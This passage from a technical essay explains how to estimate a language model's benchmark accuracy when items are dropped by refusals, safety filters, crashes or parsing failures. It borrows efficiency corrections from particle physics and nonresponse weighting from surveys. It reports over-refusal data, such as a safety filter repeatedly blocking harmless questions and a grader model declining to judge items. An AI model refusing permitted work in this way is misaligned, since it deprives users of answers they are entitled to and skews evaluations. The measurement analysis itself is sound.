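If the grader does make mistakes, the zeros become small positive numbers, and the prior matters again. For a run in which every item gets a score, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a direct solution, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

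accuracy = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Here p is the share of answers marked correct, q1 is the probability that the grader marks a right answer correct, and q0 is the probability that it marks a wrong answer incorrect. If p is 75%, q1 is 95% and q0 is 90%, the accuracy is 76.5%. D'Agostini's procedure, starting from a prior of one half, gives 69%, 74% and 76% in its first three rounds and approaches the same value. An evaluator can estimate q1 and q0 by testing the grader on answers whose correct marks are already known. A dropped item usually has no answer to check, so the rest of this section assumes a perfect grader and covers only dropped items.

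### Equal efficiencies cancel

If the two efficiencies are equal, the formula simplifies to

(k/ε) / (k/ε + (m − k)/ε) = k/m

which is the answered-only score. In the invented run, an evaluator who divides the 60 correct and 20 incorrect items by 0.8 gets 75 and 25. The counts are larger, but the score is still 75%.

So the obvious way to borrow from physics, dividing by the share of items that got a score, gives the same result as leaving out the dropped items. Anyone who uses the answered-only score to estimate would-be accuracy has therefore already made an efficiency correction, with ε1 and ε2 set equal.

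Equal efficiencies do not require losses completely at random. A filter could block only biology questions and still leave the efficiencies equal, provided the model is as accurate on biology as on everything else and the filter's decisions don't depend on whether the model would have been right. Most benchmarks are unlikely to meet these conditions. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) study classifiers that can decline to answer and define a "counterfactual score", which is the same as would-be accuracy. The answered-only score would be representative if losses were completely at random, but they consider that unrealistic because a classifier may abstain on exactly the inputs it handles badly.

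Refusal rates can vary greatly with the subject of the prompt. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, answered 40 of 60 prompts about Americans in one dataset and 17 of 60 about North Koreans, efficiencies of 67% and 28%. These prompts have no right answers, so the experiment does not measure ε1 or ε2. But on a benchmark where both refusals and accuracy varied this much between subjects, ε1 and ε2 would be equal only by coincidence.

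A grader can also cause uneven losses. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models as graders, one model declined to judge a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none. An evaluator who used the first grader would lose scores for reasons unrelated to whether the tested model refused. *JudgeSense* reports that the verdicts were not missing at random, so leaving them out could bias the tested model's score.

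Even counting the losses takes care. In a second dataset, Kashif and colleagues' original search pattern found 71 refusals, with Llama refusing prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans. The pattern had missed 20 refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, because Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Including them raised the total to 91 and the ratio to 1.76.

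### Only the ratio matters

If the efficiencies differ, the correction is easiest to follow in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Dividing the estimated would-be correct items by the would-be incorrect ones gives

corrected odds = (k/ε1) / ((m − k)/ε2) = observed odds / r, where r = ε1/ε2

The efficiency ratio r compares how likely would-be correct and would-be incorrect items are to get a score. The correction depends on the two efficiencies only through their ratio, so efficiencies of 0.4 and 0.2 give the same correction as 0.8 and 0.4.

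The observed odds in the invented run are 60 to 20, or 3. If r is 0.75, the corrected odds are 4, which means four right answers in every five, or 80%. If r is 2, the corrected odds are 1.5, or 60%. The answered-only score is too high when r is above 1, as it may be with a time limit, and too low when r is below 1, as with a filter that mostly blocks good answers.

The same r moves some scores more than others. An r of 2 lowers a score of 75% to 60%, but a score of 95% only to about 90%.

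The ratio of survival rates, r, is easy to confuse with the ratio of losses. Suppose a filter blocks 20% of would-be correct items and 10% of would-be incorrect ones. Correct items are twice as likely to be blocked, but r is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, and the correction raises a 75% score only to about 77%. If the filter blocked 2% and 1%, r would be 0.99 and the correction would hardly change the score.

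Physicists also use ratios to reduce errors in simulated efficiencies. The LHCb experiment at CERN compares how often certain particles decay into muons and into electrons, which its detector does not record equally well. *Test of lepton universality in b → s ℓ+ ℓ− decays* (2022) divides this comparison by the same comparison for a better-understood decay, so much of the efficiency error cancels.

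Something similar can happen when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose their observed scores are 75% and 60%, which are odds of 3 and 1.5. If r is 2 for both, their would-be accuracies are 60% and 43%. Both observed scores were much too high, but the first model's odds are still twice the second's, and the ranking is unchanged. The cancellation fails if the models have different values of r, which is likely when only one has a strict safety filter.

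### The missing equation

The evaluator has one advantage over the physicist, the total number of items. Let T be the number of items the model would have got right if it had answered them all. Apart from chance variation, the counts must satisfy two equations:

k = ε1 × T

m − k = ε2 × (N − T)

Dividing each equation by its efficiency and adding the results gives

k/ε1 + (m − k)/ε2 = N

This constraint still leaves only two independent equations for three unknowns, T, ε1 and ε2. In the invented run, any T from 60 to 80 satisfies both equations exactly if ε1 is 60/T and ε2 is 20/(100 − T), which are both valid probabilities. The counts therefore fit every would-be accuracy from 60% to 80% equally well.

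The table lists six of these solutions, including the filters and the time limit from the earlier discussion of missing data. Every row has 60 items scored correct, 20 scored incorrect and 20 dropped.

| Dropped items the model would have got right | ε1 | ε2 | r | Would-be accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 19 (filter that blocks good answers) | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 79% |
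| 15 (random outage) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 (filter on biology questions) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 70% |
| 2 (time limit) | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1.84 | 62% |
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 60% |

The last row gives the zero-filled score, the kind that Xun and colleagues report. Anyone who reads such a score as would-be accuracy assumes that ε1 is 1, meaning that the evaluation never loses an item the model would have got right.

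Because the evaluator knows N, they need only one of ε1, ε2 or r, as long as it is not just a guess. For example, if ε1 is 0.9, T is 60/0.9, or about 67, and the second equation gives an ε2 of about 0.6.

N also provides a check on proposed values for the two efficiencies. If both were 0.9, there would be 67 would-be correct items and 22 would-be incorrect ones, 11 short of the benchmark's 100. Chance can explain a small shortfall, but this one is more than three times the typical variation for a run of this size. The check does not distinguish between pairs of efficiencies whose implied item counts do add up to 100, and the table contains six such pairs.

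The same problem arises in surveys when some people do not answer a yes-or-no question. In *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, Gustafson and Greenland (2009) express the share of people who would say yes in terms of three quantities: the response rate, the share of yes answers among those who replied, and a number γ that compares the odds of a yes among people who did not reply with the odds among those who did. The data depend only on the first two. As in D'Agostini's remark, a Bayesian analyst who starts with a range of beliefs about γ therefore ends with exactly the same range, however many people replied.

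They also simulated surveys of 500 people, typically with about two-thirds replying. An analyst who ignored γ computed ordinary 95% intervals as if the replies were a random sample. When the odds among people who didn't reply could be anywhere from about a seventh to seven times the odds among those who did, these intervals contained the true value only 42% of the time. Allowing for that range of γ raised coverage to 95%, but increased the average width of the intervals from 11 to 28 percentage points. If the true range was wider than the analyst had allowed, coverage fell to 80%.

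A larger benchmark would not correct this bias. It shrinks the error bar around the answered-only score, but if the efficiencies are unequal, that score still estimates the wrong quantity.

Some survey researchers get another equation by contacting people more than once. With a yes-or-no question and two calls, *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) counts six unknown probabilities. The data determine four of them, and all six must add up to 1, so one more condition is needed. The researchers assume that the link between a person's answer and their reluctance to respond is the same on both calls. The problem then has a solution, but its accuracy depends on that assumption.

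### What an added assumption buys

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) derive the same two equations in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, starting from a different problem. Companies that run chatbots often ask users to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Most users do neither, and unhappy users are more likely to click than happy ones, so the share of thumbs-up clicks can make a chatbot look much worse than it is.

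An interaction without a click is like a dropped item. For each topic, the company can count the interactions (N), the clicks (m) and the thumbs-up (k). It wants the share of satisfactory interactions, but it does not know the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click, ε1 and ε2. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as two equations in three unknowns, and their experiment shows how much the result can depend on the extra assumption chosen to solve them.

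They took a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already graded and treated a grade of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. By this standard the true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. They then simulated users who clicked at different rates on different topics, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. About one interaction in six received feedback. Finally, they hid the grades and tried to recover the 62.5% from the clicks:

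| Assumption about response rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None stated, simple share of thumbs-up | 26% | Not given |
| Equal for satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic | 36% | 33–40% |
| Unequal, but the same in every topic | 85% | 83–86% |
| Unequal and different by topic, with only vague priors | 30% | 14–53% |
| Unequal and different by topic, with informative priors | 55% | 38–72% |

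Only the last interval contains the true value. The model that produced it has priors that put the response rate of satisfied users at around 7% and make dissatisfied users around two and a half times as likely to click, with a fairly wide margin on both. The prior for satisfaction remains vague. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, the intervals from this model contained the true value every time, while the much narrower intervals from the model with equal response rates never did.

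A model's fit to the clicks is a poor guide to which assumption is right. The equal-rate model and the one with informative priors predicted held-out feedback counts almost equally well, yet one missed the true satisfaction rate by 26 points and the other by 8. Both are consistent with the clicks, just as all six rows of the benchmark table are consistent with the same 60, 20 and 20.

The added assumption increases the error when it is wrong. In a version of the experiment where dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than satisfied ones, the simple share of thumbs-up was off by 2.5 points and the equal-rate model by less than 1. The model with informative priors was off by 12.5 points because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

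The main test also favoured those priors. The simulation drew the response rates of satisfied users evenly from between 2% and 12%, which average exactly the 7% at the centre of the prior. The estimate depends mostly on that 7%. Thumbs-up came to about 4.4% of all interactions, and dividing 4.4 by 7 gives about 62%, almost exactly the true satisfaction rate. A company with a real chatbot would not have such an accurate guess.

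Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can estimate suitable values from its own dashboard by assuming that about half of all interactions are satisfactory. If thumbs-up come to 5% of interactions, the response rate of satisfied users must then be about 10%. But dividing the 5% by that 10% returns the assumed satisfaction rate of 50%, as it would for any other number on the dashboard. They reply that their priors are wide enough to allow for a poor guess, and that a company should set them once, using past data, and not change them afterwards. The estimate could then reflect later changes in satisfaction, as long as users' clicking habits stay the same, but its overall level would still depend partly on the original guess of one half.

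## Where the efficiencies could come from

A company that guesses how often its satisfied users click can't check the guess, because it never hears from the ones who don't. Particle physicists don't have to guess how often their detector misses events, because they can estimate it by simulating events, including the ones the detector will miss. Nobody can simulate a language model's lost answers this way, but evaluators have several substitutes. Each works for some dropped items and gives wrong estimates for others.

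### Counting survivors in a simulation

Neutrinos rarely interact with anything. Physicists want to know how likely one is to hit an atomic nucleus, and what comes out when it does. They call this likelihood a cross section. Gardiner (2024), in *Mathematical methods for neutrino cross-section extraction*, reviews how they calculate it. After subtracting the estimated background, they correct for misplaced and missed events much as D'Agostini does. The efficiency comes from a simple count:

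efficiency of a bin = simulated events in the bin that survive / all simulated events in the bin

An event survives if the simulated detector records it and it passes the same selection as the real data. If physicists simulate 10,000 events in a bin and 3,000 survive, the efficiency is 30%.

Physicists work hard to make the simulation realistic. *Measurement of double-differential cross sections for mesonless charged-current muon neutrino interactions* (Abratenko, Alterkait and colleagues, 2024) uses data from MicroBooNE, a liquid-argon detector at Fermilab. The team simulated everything from the neutrino beam to the detector's electronics, and adjusted four parameters in the collision model to fit data from another experiment, T2K. For cosmic rays and other background, they used real recordings made with the beam off and overlaid the simulated collisions on them.

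They also compared simulated events with real ones, for example on a score that separates neutrinos from cosmic rays. A clear mismatch would suggest that the efficiency is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because the only real events in the comparison are those the detector recorded.

Physicists can restrict a measurement to conditions in which the detector performs well. Abratenko and colleagues counted only collisions well inside the argon, where the efficiency was reasonably high and they understood the detector's response. They also set limits on the momentum of the outgoing particles, partly for the same reason. An evaluator can similarly restrict estimates of would-be accuracy to subjects in which few items dropped out.

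### Efficiencies that vary inside a bin

Even a perfect model of the detector can give the wrong efficiency. A bin covers a range of events, and the detector may record some of them more easily than others. The bin's efficiency is then an average that depends on how many events of each sort the simulation puts in the bin. The simulation gets that mixture from a theory of how neutrinos interact, which is the kind of theory the experiment is meant to test.

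Suppose a detector records 20% of the slow protons in a bin and 60% of the fast ones. If the simulation contains equal numbers of both, it gives an efficiency of 40% for the bin. But if 750 of 1,000 real events have slow protons and 250 have fast ones, the detector records 150 of each, or 300 in total. Dividing 300 by 0.4 gives 750 events, a quarter too few, even though the simulation has the correct efficiency for both slow and fast protons.

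Narrower bins help, but events in the same bin can still differ in a quantity that the bins ignore. If the physicist sorts events only by the direction of one outgoing particle, each bin still contains protons of many speeds.

One way to deal with this is to try different theories. Gardiner says experiments create many alternative simulations, called universes, each with somewhat different assumptions. Physicists on MINERvA, another Fermilab experiment, recalculate the efficiencies and the final cross section in every universe and take the spread of the results as part of the uncertainty.

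MicroBooNE physicists used forward-folding in two early measurements because they were worried about dependence on the model. Instead of correcting the data, they applied the detector's distortions to each theory's predictions and compared the results with the raw counts. Other physicists pointed out limitations in how MicroBooNE had done it and discouraged further use, and the collaboration has since gone back to publishing corrected data. Forward-folding also needs the efficiency, because each bin's prediction has to be multiplied by it.

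"Would-be correct" is a very broad category of benchmark items. Suppose a filter blocks half of all biology items and nothing else, whether or not the model would have been right. If biology items make up 40% of those the model would get right, ε1 is 0.80. On a benchmark where they make up only 10%, ε1 is 0.95. An evaluator who measured ε1 on one benchmark and used it on the other would correct the score by the wrong amount, even with the same model and filter.

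### The record that evaluators lack

A simulated event has a true value even if the detector misses it. The benchmark equivalent would be a record of what the model would have answered on the items it dropped. With that record, the evaluator could count the correct answers among them.

A sample would be enough. Let g be the share of dropped items that the model would have got right. The number of would-be correct items is then

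T = k + g × (N − m)

In the invented run, a g of 0.5 means that 70 items would have been correct, as in the earlier example of a filter on biology questions. The evaluator then does not need the efficiencies.

All the substitutes below estimate g or T. They differ in how closely the answers they produce resemble the lost ones.

### Rerunning failed attempts

The most direct substitute is to rerun the failed items with the same prompt, settings and limits, and use the share of right answers as g. This assumes that the failure was unrelated to the answer the model was producing. The assumption is reasonable for a network outage but much less so for a filter that reads the model's output, because answers that get through on a second attempt may differ systematically from those the filter stopped.

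A second attempt can also give a different result from the first. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Reruns can therefore estimate how many of the lost answers were right, but not which ones. With 20 dropped items and a g near 0.5, the standard error of g is about 11 percentage points, or about 2 points on the score for the whole benchmark.

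The main sign of failure is an item that fails every time. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 open questions about language and literature. Claude Fable 5 returned no text on six of them after three attempts each. In a separate run to test reproducibility, the researchers used up to ten reworded versions of each of 222 questions, 2,131 prompts in all. Fable 5 failed on 47 of these prompts, and the logs show that a safety filter was active each time.

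Three questions failed in every version, and all three were among the original six blanks. They account for at most 30 of the 47 failures, so at least 17 failures were on questions that got a usable answer in some other version. A question with a 50% chance of being blocked each time would be blocked ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. So the losses on these three questions look fixed, while some of the others look closer to random. The researchers could not confirm that the filter also caused the six original blanks.

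The fixed losses were not on obviously dangerous questions. One asked for a linguistic analysis of a nonsense sentence, "precutatording aferts can be retrous", and another contained a passage of Kant with the word "genome" inserted. Repeating such questions recovers no answers. An evaluator who estimated g from only the recovered items would be assuming that the model does equally well on the rest.

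A model can also fail to answer a question every time under one group of settings and never under another. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning produced no readable answer to 757 of the 2,131 reworded prompts, including every version of 23 questions, but left no blanks in the original run. Its temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 1 in the original run and 0 in the reworded one. The temperature change may explain the difference, although the wording also changed.

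### Rerunning with looser limits

If a task failed because it ran out of memory or time, giving it more can make the test easier, as Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* shows for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers originally stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, even briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

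Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict resource limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, the score changed no more than chance would explain (p = 0.40). Most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway, because the model was not heading toward a correct solution when it hit the limit.

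This is about as close as an evaluator can get to the physicist's simulation, since Anthropic could see how the tasks turned out both with and without the loss. It also suggests that g was close to zero for these crashes, so leaving them out would have inflated the model's score. If a model would get 60% of all tasks right and would have failed all of the 5.8% that crashed, its answered-only score would be 60/94.2, or about 64%.

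When resources were raised beyond three times the recommended amount, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4. Tasks that no longer ended in errors can explain at most 1.6 of those points. The rest must have come from tasks that had previously run to the end and failed, and that the model could now solve, for example by installing large software packages. With no resource limit, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit.

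The sign of failure is a score that rises by more than the number of recovered runs. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### Rereading unparseable outputs

When the software cannot read an answer, the evaluator can have a person or a second language model mark the existing text instead of running a new attempt. This assumes that the text contains a final answer and that the new reader marks it accurately.

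Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested how much difference this makes. They gave 36 models 15 sets of questions and asked them to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. They graded the responses with a regular expression (regex), a fixed text pattern for finding the answer, and compared the results with the grades of a language model that had read the full responses. Eleven people graded a sample, and their grades matched the language model's 97.5% of the time.

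On open-ended maths questions, the regex failed to find an answer in more than 60% of the responses from Llama-3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B. These failures lowered Llama's accuracy by 29.0 percentage points and Qwen's by 2.6. Dividing the points lost by the failure rate gives g, the share of unreadable responses that were right, which was a little under half for Llama and about one in eight for Qwen.

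An evaluator who estimated g by rereading Llama's responses and then applied it to Qwen would have been badly wrong. The researchers stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of Qwen's before the model reached an answer, but the published figures don't show whether this happened.

Rereading only the unparseable responses can also miss a larger problem. Gemma-3 27B almost always followed the required format on questions about a given passage, yet the software lowered its accuracy by 28.7 points. The software extracted the answers but often marked correct ones wrong because they were too wordy to match the reference. These items have a score, so they don't appear among the dropped ones, and the evaluator should also reread some of the parsed responses to find them.

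One sign that rereading has failed is that the reader finds no final answer, or several contradictory ones, which leaves nothing definite to mark. Another is that the reader and a careful human disagree on responses that are easy to read. A language model that is good at maths can also wrongly give credit for an answer that it worked out itself from an unfinished calculation.

### Asking for an answer after an abstention

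When a model declines to answer because it lacks information, the evaluator can ask again and explicitly allow a guess. Xun and colleagues did this in the experiment where they removed the images from medical exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had left 746 answers empty, so the researchers sent these questions again, still without the images, and asked for a best guess.

Both models almost always complied. GPT-5 gave a readable answer to 250 of 260 questions and got 25.0% right, and GPT-5 mini answered 475 of 486 and got 24.5% right. Random guessing would give about 20%. The researchers conclude that the models had abstained because they were uncertain, not too cautious. The combined results are slightly too high for pure chance, so the models may have known a little.

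This control gives a real value of g, about 0.25. With the refusal rates and scores that the researchers report, it is enough to calculate the efficiencies:

| Questions with the image removed | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 56.8% | 49.2% |
| Score with the forced guesses filled in | 59.6% | 54.2% |
| Score with refusals left out | 64.0% | 61.7% |
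| ε1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| ε2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| r | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Leaving out the refusals would have overstated how accurate the models would be if they never refused, by about 4 points for GPT-5 and nearly 8 for GPT-5 mini. The refusal rates come from a later count that found 67 more refusals than the 746 in the control, so the table's figures depend on the assumption that the models would have guessed as well on those 67 as on the 746.

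The choice also changed how much the images appeared to help, which Xun and colleagues wanted to measure. When refusals were counted as wrong, removing the images lowered the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 22.9 and 23.1 points. The drops were 17.0 and 12.2 points when the refused questions were left out, and 20.1 and 18.1 points when the guesses were filled in.

The procedure assumes that telling the model it may guess changes only whether it answers. An evaluator can test this by adding the same instruction to questions the model had already answered. If the scores on those questions change, the instruction affects more than whether the model answers. Continued refusals are also a problem, because the questions the model still refuses may differ from the ones it answered once it was allowed to guess.

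Forced guesses also suit only some refusals. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that lacks an image can still pick an option. Safety refusals have a different cause, so we can't infer from the low value of g found here whether a model knew the answer to a question it declined for safety reasons.

### The same model without the added filter

The best evidence on safety blocks may come from the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is less restricted, and only vetted users have direct access to it. If nothing else differs, its score estimates the accuracy Fable 5.1 would have if its safeguards didn't block it.

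On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that emphasize science and engineering, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic ran both models in the same software with the same maximum effort, and averaged the scores over 10 attempts per task for Mythos 5.1 and 15 for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points. The 5.1-point gap is therefore about twice its standard error, and the true difference could be close to zero or as large as 10 points.

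The less restricted model's score gives T, the unknown in the two equations. If every blocked attempt counted as wrong, ε1 would be 55.8/60.9, or about 0.92, and the evaluator would need only the number of blocked attempts to find ε2. If a fallback model answered some of the blocked tasks, the 55.8% includes points from its answers, and Fable 5.1's real ε1 is lower.

This comparison assumes that the second configuration has no relevant safeguards. Anthropic says in one part of the system card that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards" and in another that its safeguards are more permissive. If any remaining safeguards blocked tasks, 60.9% would underestimate would-be accuracy. A good check is to compare the two configurations on tasks where no safeguard was triggered. They should score about the same, and a clear difference would mean that something besides the filter had changed.

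Few evaluators can do any of this. Anthropic's summary of capability results gives a separate figure for each configuration only for Terminal-Bench 4.0, so even readers of the system card cannot calculate the gap between configurations for the other benchmarks in that summary.

### Another model on the same items

An evaluator can nearly always find another model that answered the dropped items. The evaluator can use that model's answers to check whether those items are unusually hard, but not to determine what the tested model would have said.

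Suppose a reference model answers all 100 items in the invented run. It gets 48 of the 80 scored items right (odds of 1.5) and 6 of the 20 dropped items right (odds of 0.43), so its odds on the dropped items are 0.29 times its odds on the scored ones. The tested model's odds on the scored items are 3, and the same reduction would give it odds of about 0.86 on the dropped ones. Its g would then be 46%, and its would-be accuracy on the whole benchmark would be about 69%.

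The calculation assumes that whatever makes the dropped items harder for one model makes them harder for the other to the same degree. The calculation is more convincing if several reference models give similar results and if, among the items they all answered, the models tend to get the same ones right.

LALA allows a rough test of whether the six questions Fable 5 left blank in the original run were harder than usual, because the other 16 models all answered them. Based on the average scores that Foster and colleagues publish for each question, these models earned about 28% of the available marks on the six, compared with about 38% on the 222 questions used in both runs. The blank questions were therefore harder on average, but their difficulty varied. All 16 models scored zero on one of them, so Fable 5 probably lost little there, but they averaged 53% on the altered Kant passage. Six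 questions out of 222 can change the overall score by at most 2.7 points.

Ministral 3 14B Reasoning is a harder case. In the reworded run, it scored 19.3% with its failures counted as zero, well behind the related Ministral 3 14B Instruct at 27.9%. With those failures excluded, it led by 29.8% to 28.3% on the remaining 199 questions.

The Instruct model's two scores imply that it got about 24% on the 23 questions that the Reasoning model never answered, so those questions were only slightly harder. Filling in a similar score for Reasoning gives it about 29% overall, which keeps it ahead. But in the original run, where neither model left a blank, human markers gave Instruct the higher score, 34.9% to 29.7%. This is a good reason not to rely on the reference model alone, though it doesn't prove that the corrected ranking is wrong, because the markers, wordings and settings all differed between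 the runs.

A reference model is least useful when the loss of an item depends on the tested model's answer to it. If a filter blocks correct answers and lets muddled ones through, the dropped items may be of ordinary difficulty for every other model, so the comparison will show nothing unusual.

Fallbacks in the middle of a task add a further complication. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of Agents' Last Exam tasks when tested on its own and 17.6% of the tasks where it took over from Fable 5. These rates give no sign that the diverted tasks were especially hard, but Fable 5 had already done part of the work on some of them, which may have raised the 17.6% pass rate.

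## Weighting by type of item

Reruns, reference models and less restricted versions of the tested model all take money or access that an evaluator may not have. Weighting by type of item needs only the log of the run and the list of items. The evaluator sorts every item, including the dropped ones, into bins by something known in advance, such as subject, length or difficulty. They assume that within each bin the model would have done as well on the dropped items as it did on the scored ones.

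### The weighted score

Suppose bin s contains N_s items, of which m_s got a score and k_s were correct. The efficiency of the bin is its scored share, m_s/N_s. The evaluator weights each scored item by the inverse, N_s/m_s. If one item in four got a score, each scored item in that bin stands for four. Adding up the weights of the correct items and dividing by N gives

weighted score = Σs (N_s/N) × (k_s/m_s)

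This is an average of the bins' answered-only scores, weighted by each bin's share of the benchmark. The evaluator can compute it because a dropped item still has a subject and a length. The earlier formula required sorting dropped items into those the model would have answered correctly and those it would have answered incorrectly, which nobody can do.

Some physicists apply efficiencies in much the same way. According to Canelli and colleagues, the STAR experiment divides the unfolded data in each bin by that bin's efficiency, while LHCb looks up an efficiency for each reconstructed particle in a table prepared beforehand.

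Survey statisticians know the method from *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952), which weights each person in a sample by the inverse of the probability of selecting that person. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) describes weighting for nonresponse as a natural extension. The probability of ending up in the data is then the probability of selection times the probability of responding once selected. If an evaluator sends the model every item, each item's selection probability is 1, so its weight depends only on the probability of a response.

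The weights are exact when researchers choose the sampling probabilities themselves. *Context as a Resource* (2026), for example, cuts a benchmark from 150 tasks to 60 to save computation. For one type of coding task, the shorter version keeps all 10 cases that involve a real conflict and 2 of the 10 that don't, so each of those 2 counts five times. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in a similar situation, where an evaluator labels only a sample of a model's outputs. With refusals and crashes, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from the shares of items that were scored. As *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out, the weighting is then valid only if the model of who responds is correct.

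### An example with 100 items

Take another invented run, in which a safety filter blocks most questions about life science:

| | Items | Scored | Correct | Efficiency | Weight | Correct, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 60 | 60 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| Life science | 40 | 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 53 | | | 68 |

The zero-filled score is 53%, the answered-only score is 75.7% (53/70), and the weighted score is 68%. The answered-only score is higher than the weighted score because general items, on which the model does better, make up 86% of the answered items but only 60% of the benchmark.

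The result agrees with the earlier formula. If the model would have got 68 items right and 32 wrong, the run produced scored answers for 53 of the 68 (ε1 = 0.78) and 17 of the 32 (ε2 = 0.53), so the efficiency ratio r is about 1.47. The method assumes that r is 1 within each bin, but r is higher overall because the filter blocks mostly life-science items and the model is worse at those.

The correction has a price in precision. If the items are a sample of the questions the evaluator cares about, the standard error of the answered-only score is √(0.757 × 0.243 / 70), or about 5 percentage points. For the weighted score, the evaluator adds up the variance from each bin:

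standard error = √( Σs (N_s/N)² × p_s(1 − p_s)/m_s ), where p_s = k_s/m_s

The standard error is √(0.00096 + 0.00400), or about 7 points. The ten life-science answers contribute four-fifths of the variance, and changing one of them from wrong to right would raise the score by 4 points. If all 40 life-science items had passed the filter and the model's success rates had stayed the same, the standard error would have been 4.4 points.

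Neither the 5 nor the 7 allows for the assumption being wrong. If the would-be correct items within life science were twice as likely to get a score as the would-be incorrect ones, the model's true rate on life science would be a third instead of a half, and its overall score would be 61%. If the would-be incorrect items were twice as likely to get a score, the overall score would be 75%. In either case, the error in the overall score would be about as large as the standard error.

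### Choosing the bins

Little and Vartivarian conclude that it matters most for bins to predict the outcome, and that predicting the response is useful but secondary. Weighting by a property reduces bias only if the property is related both to whether people respond and to what they would have said. If it predicts only whether they respond, the weights become uneven and the estimate less precise, without reducing bias. This suggests that the bins that best predict refusals are not necessarily the best ones to use.

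Long prompts may cause more timeouts, but weighting by prompt length only adds noise if the model is equally accurate on long and short prompts. Weighting by difficulty is likely to be more useful, provided the evaluator can measure difficulty for every item without using the tested model's results, for example from the success rates of people or other models.

Bins that predict accuracy can help even when losses are random. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items, of which the model gets 90% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. An outage happens to hit 14 easy items and 6 hard ones. The answered-only score falls to 68%, while the weighted score stays at the correct 70%. Little and Vartivarian therefore call it an oversimplification to say that weighting reduces bias but increases variance, since it sometimes reduces both. In the life-science example, weighting increased the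 variance because the weights were very uneven.

Narrower bins make the assumption more believable, but each bin holds fewer items. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 problems in analysing spatial biology data, which records where in a tissue each measurement comes from. The problems cover five measurement technologies and seven kinds of task, so using both labels gives 35 possible bins with an average of about four problems each. If the model refused half the problems, about two per bin would remain, and some bins would probably have none.

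Another option is to combine the weights with a prediction for each dropped item, perhaps based on a reference model's answer. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is valid if either the weights or the predictions come from a correct model. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026), about using language models in place of survey respondents, reports simulations of this method. The average error was small when at least one of the two models was correct. When both were wrong, it was more than twenty times larger, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 81% of the time. In one case with only one wrong model, coverage fell slightly below 95% even though the estimate had almost no bias.

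### Testing the assumption where the truth is known

The weights are based on the assumption that, within a bin, whether an item is dropped is unrelated to the outcome it would have had. This is Rubin's "missing at random", with the bins as the observed data. Physicists make a similar assumption when they use OmniFold, a machine-learning method of unfolding. By default, if the detector missed a simulated event, OmniFold gives that event the average weight of the events in the same region.

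It is hard to say in general whether safety refusals meet this condition. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates several kinds of missing scores. It lists safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, but it also imitates the effect of safety mechanisms by deleting wrong answers. The answered-only score needs no correction if the gaps are completely random, but it is too high if wrong answers are deleted. Weighting by subject would not fully correct this, because wrong answers would still be more likely than right ones to go missing within a subject.

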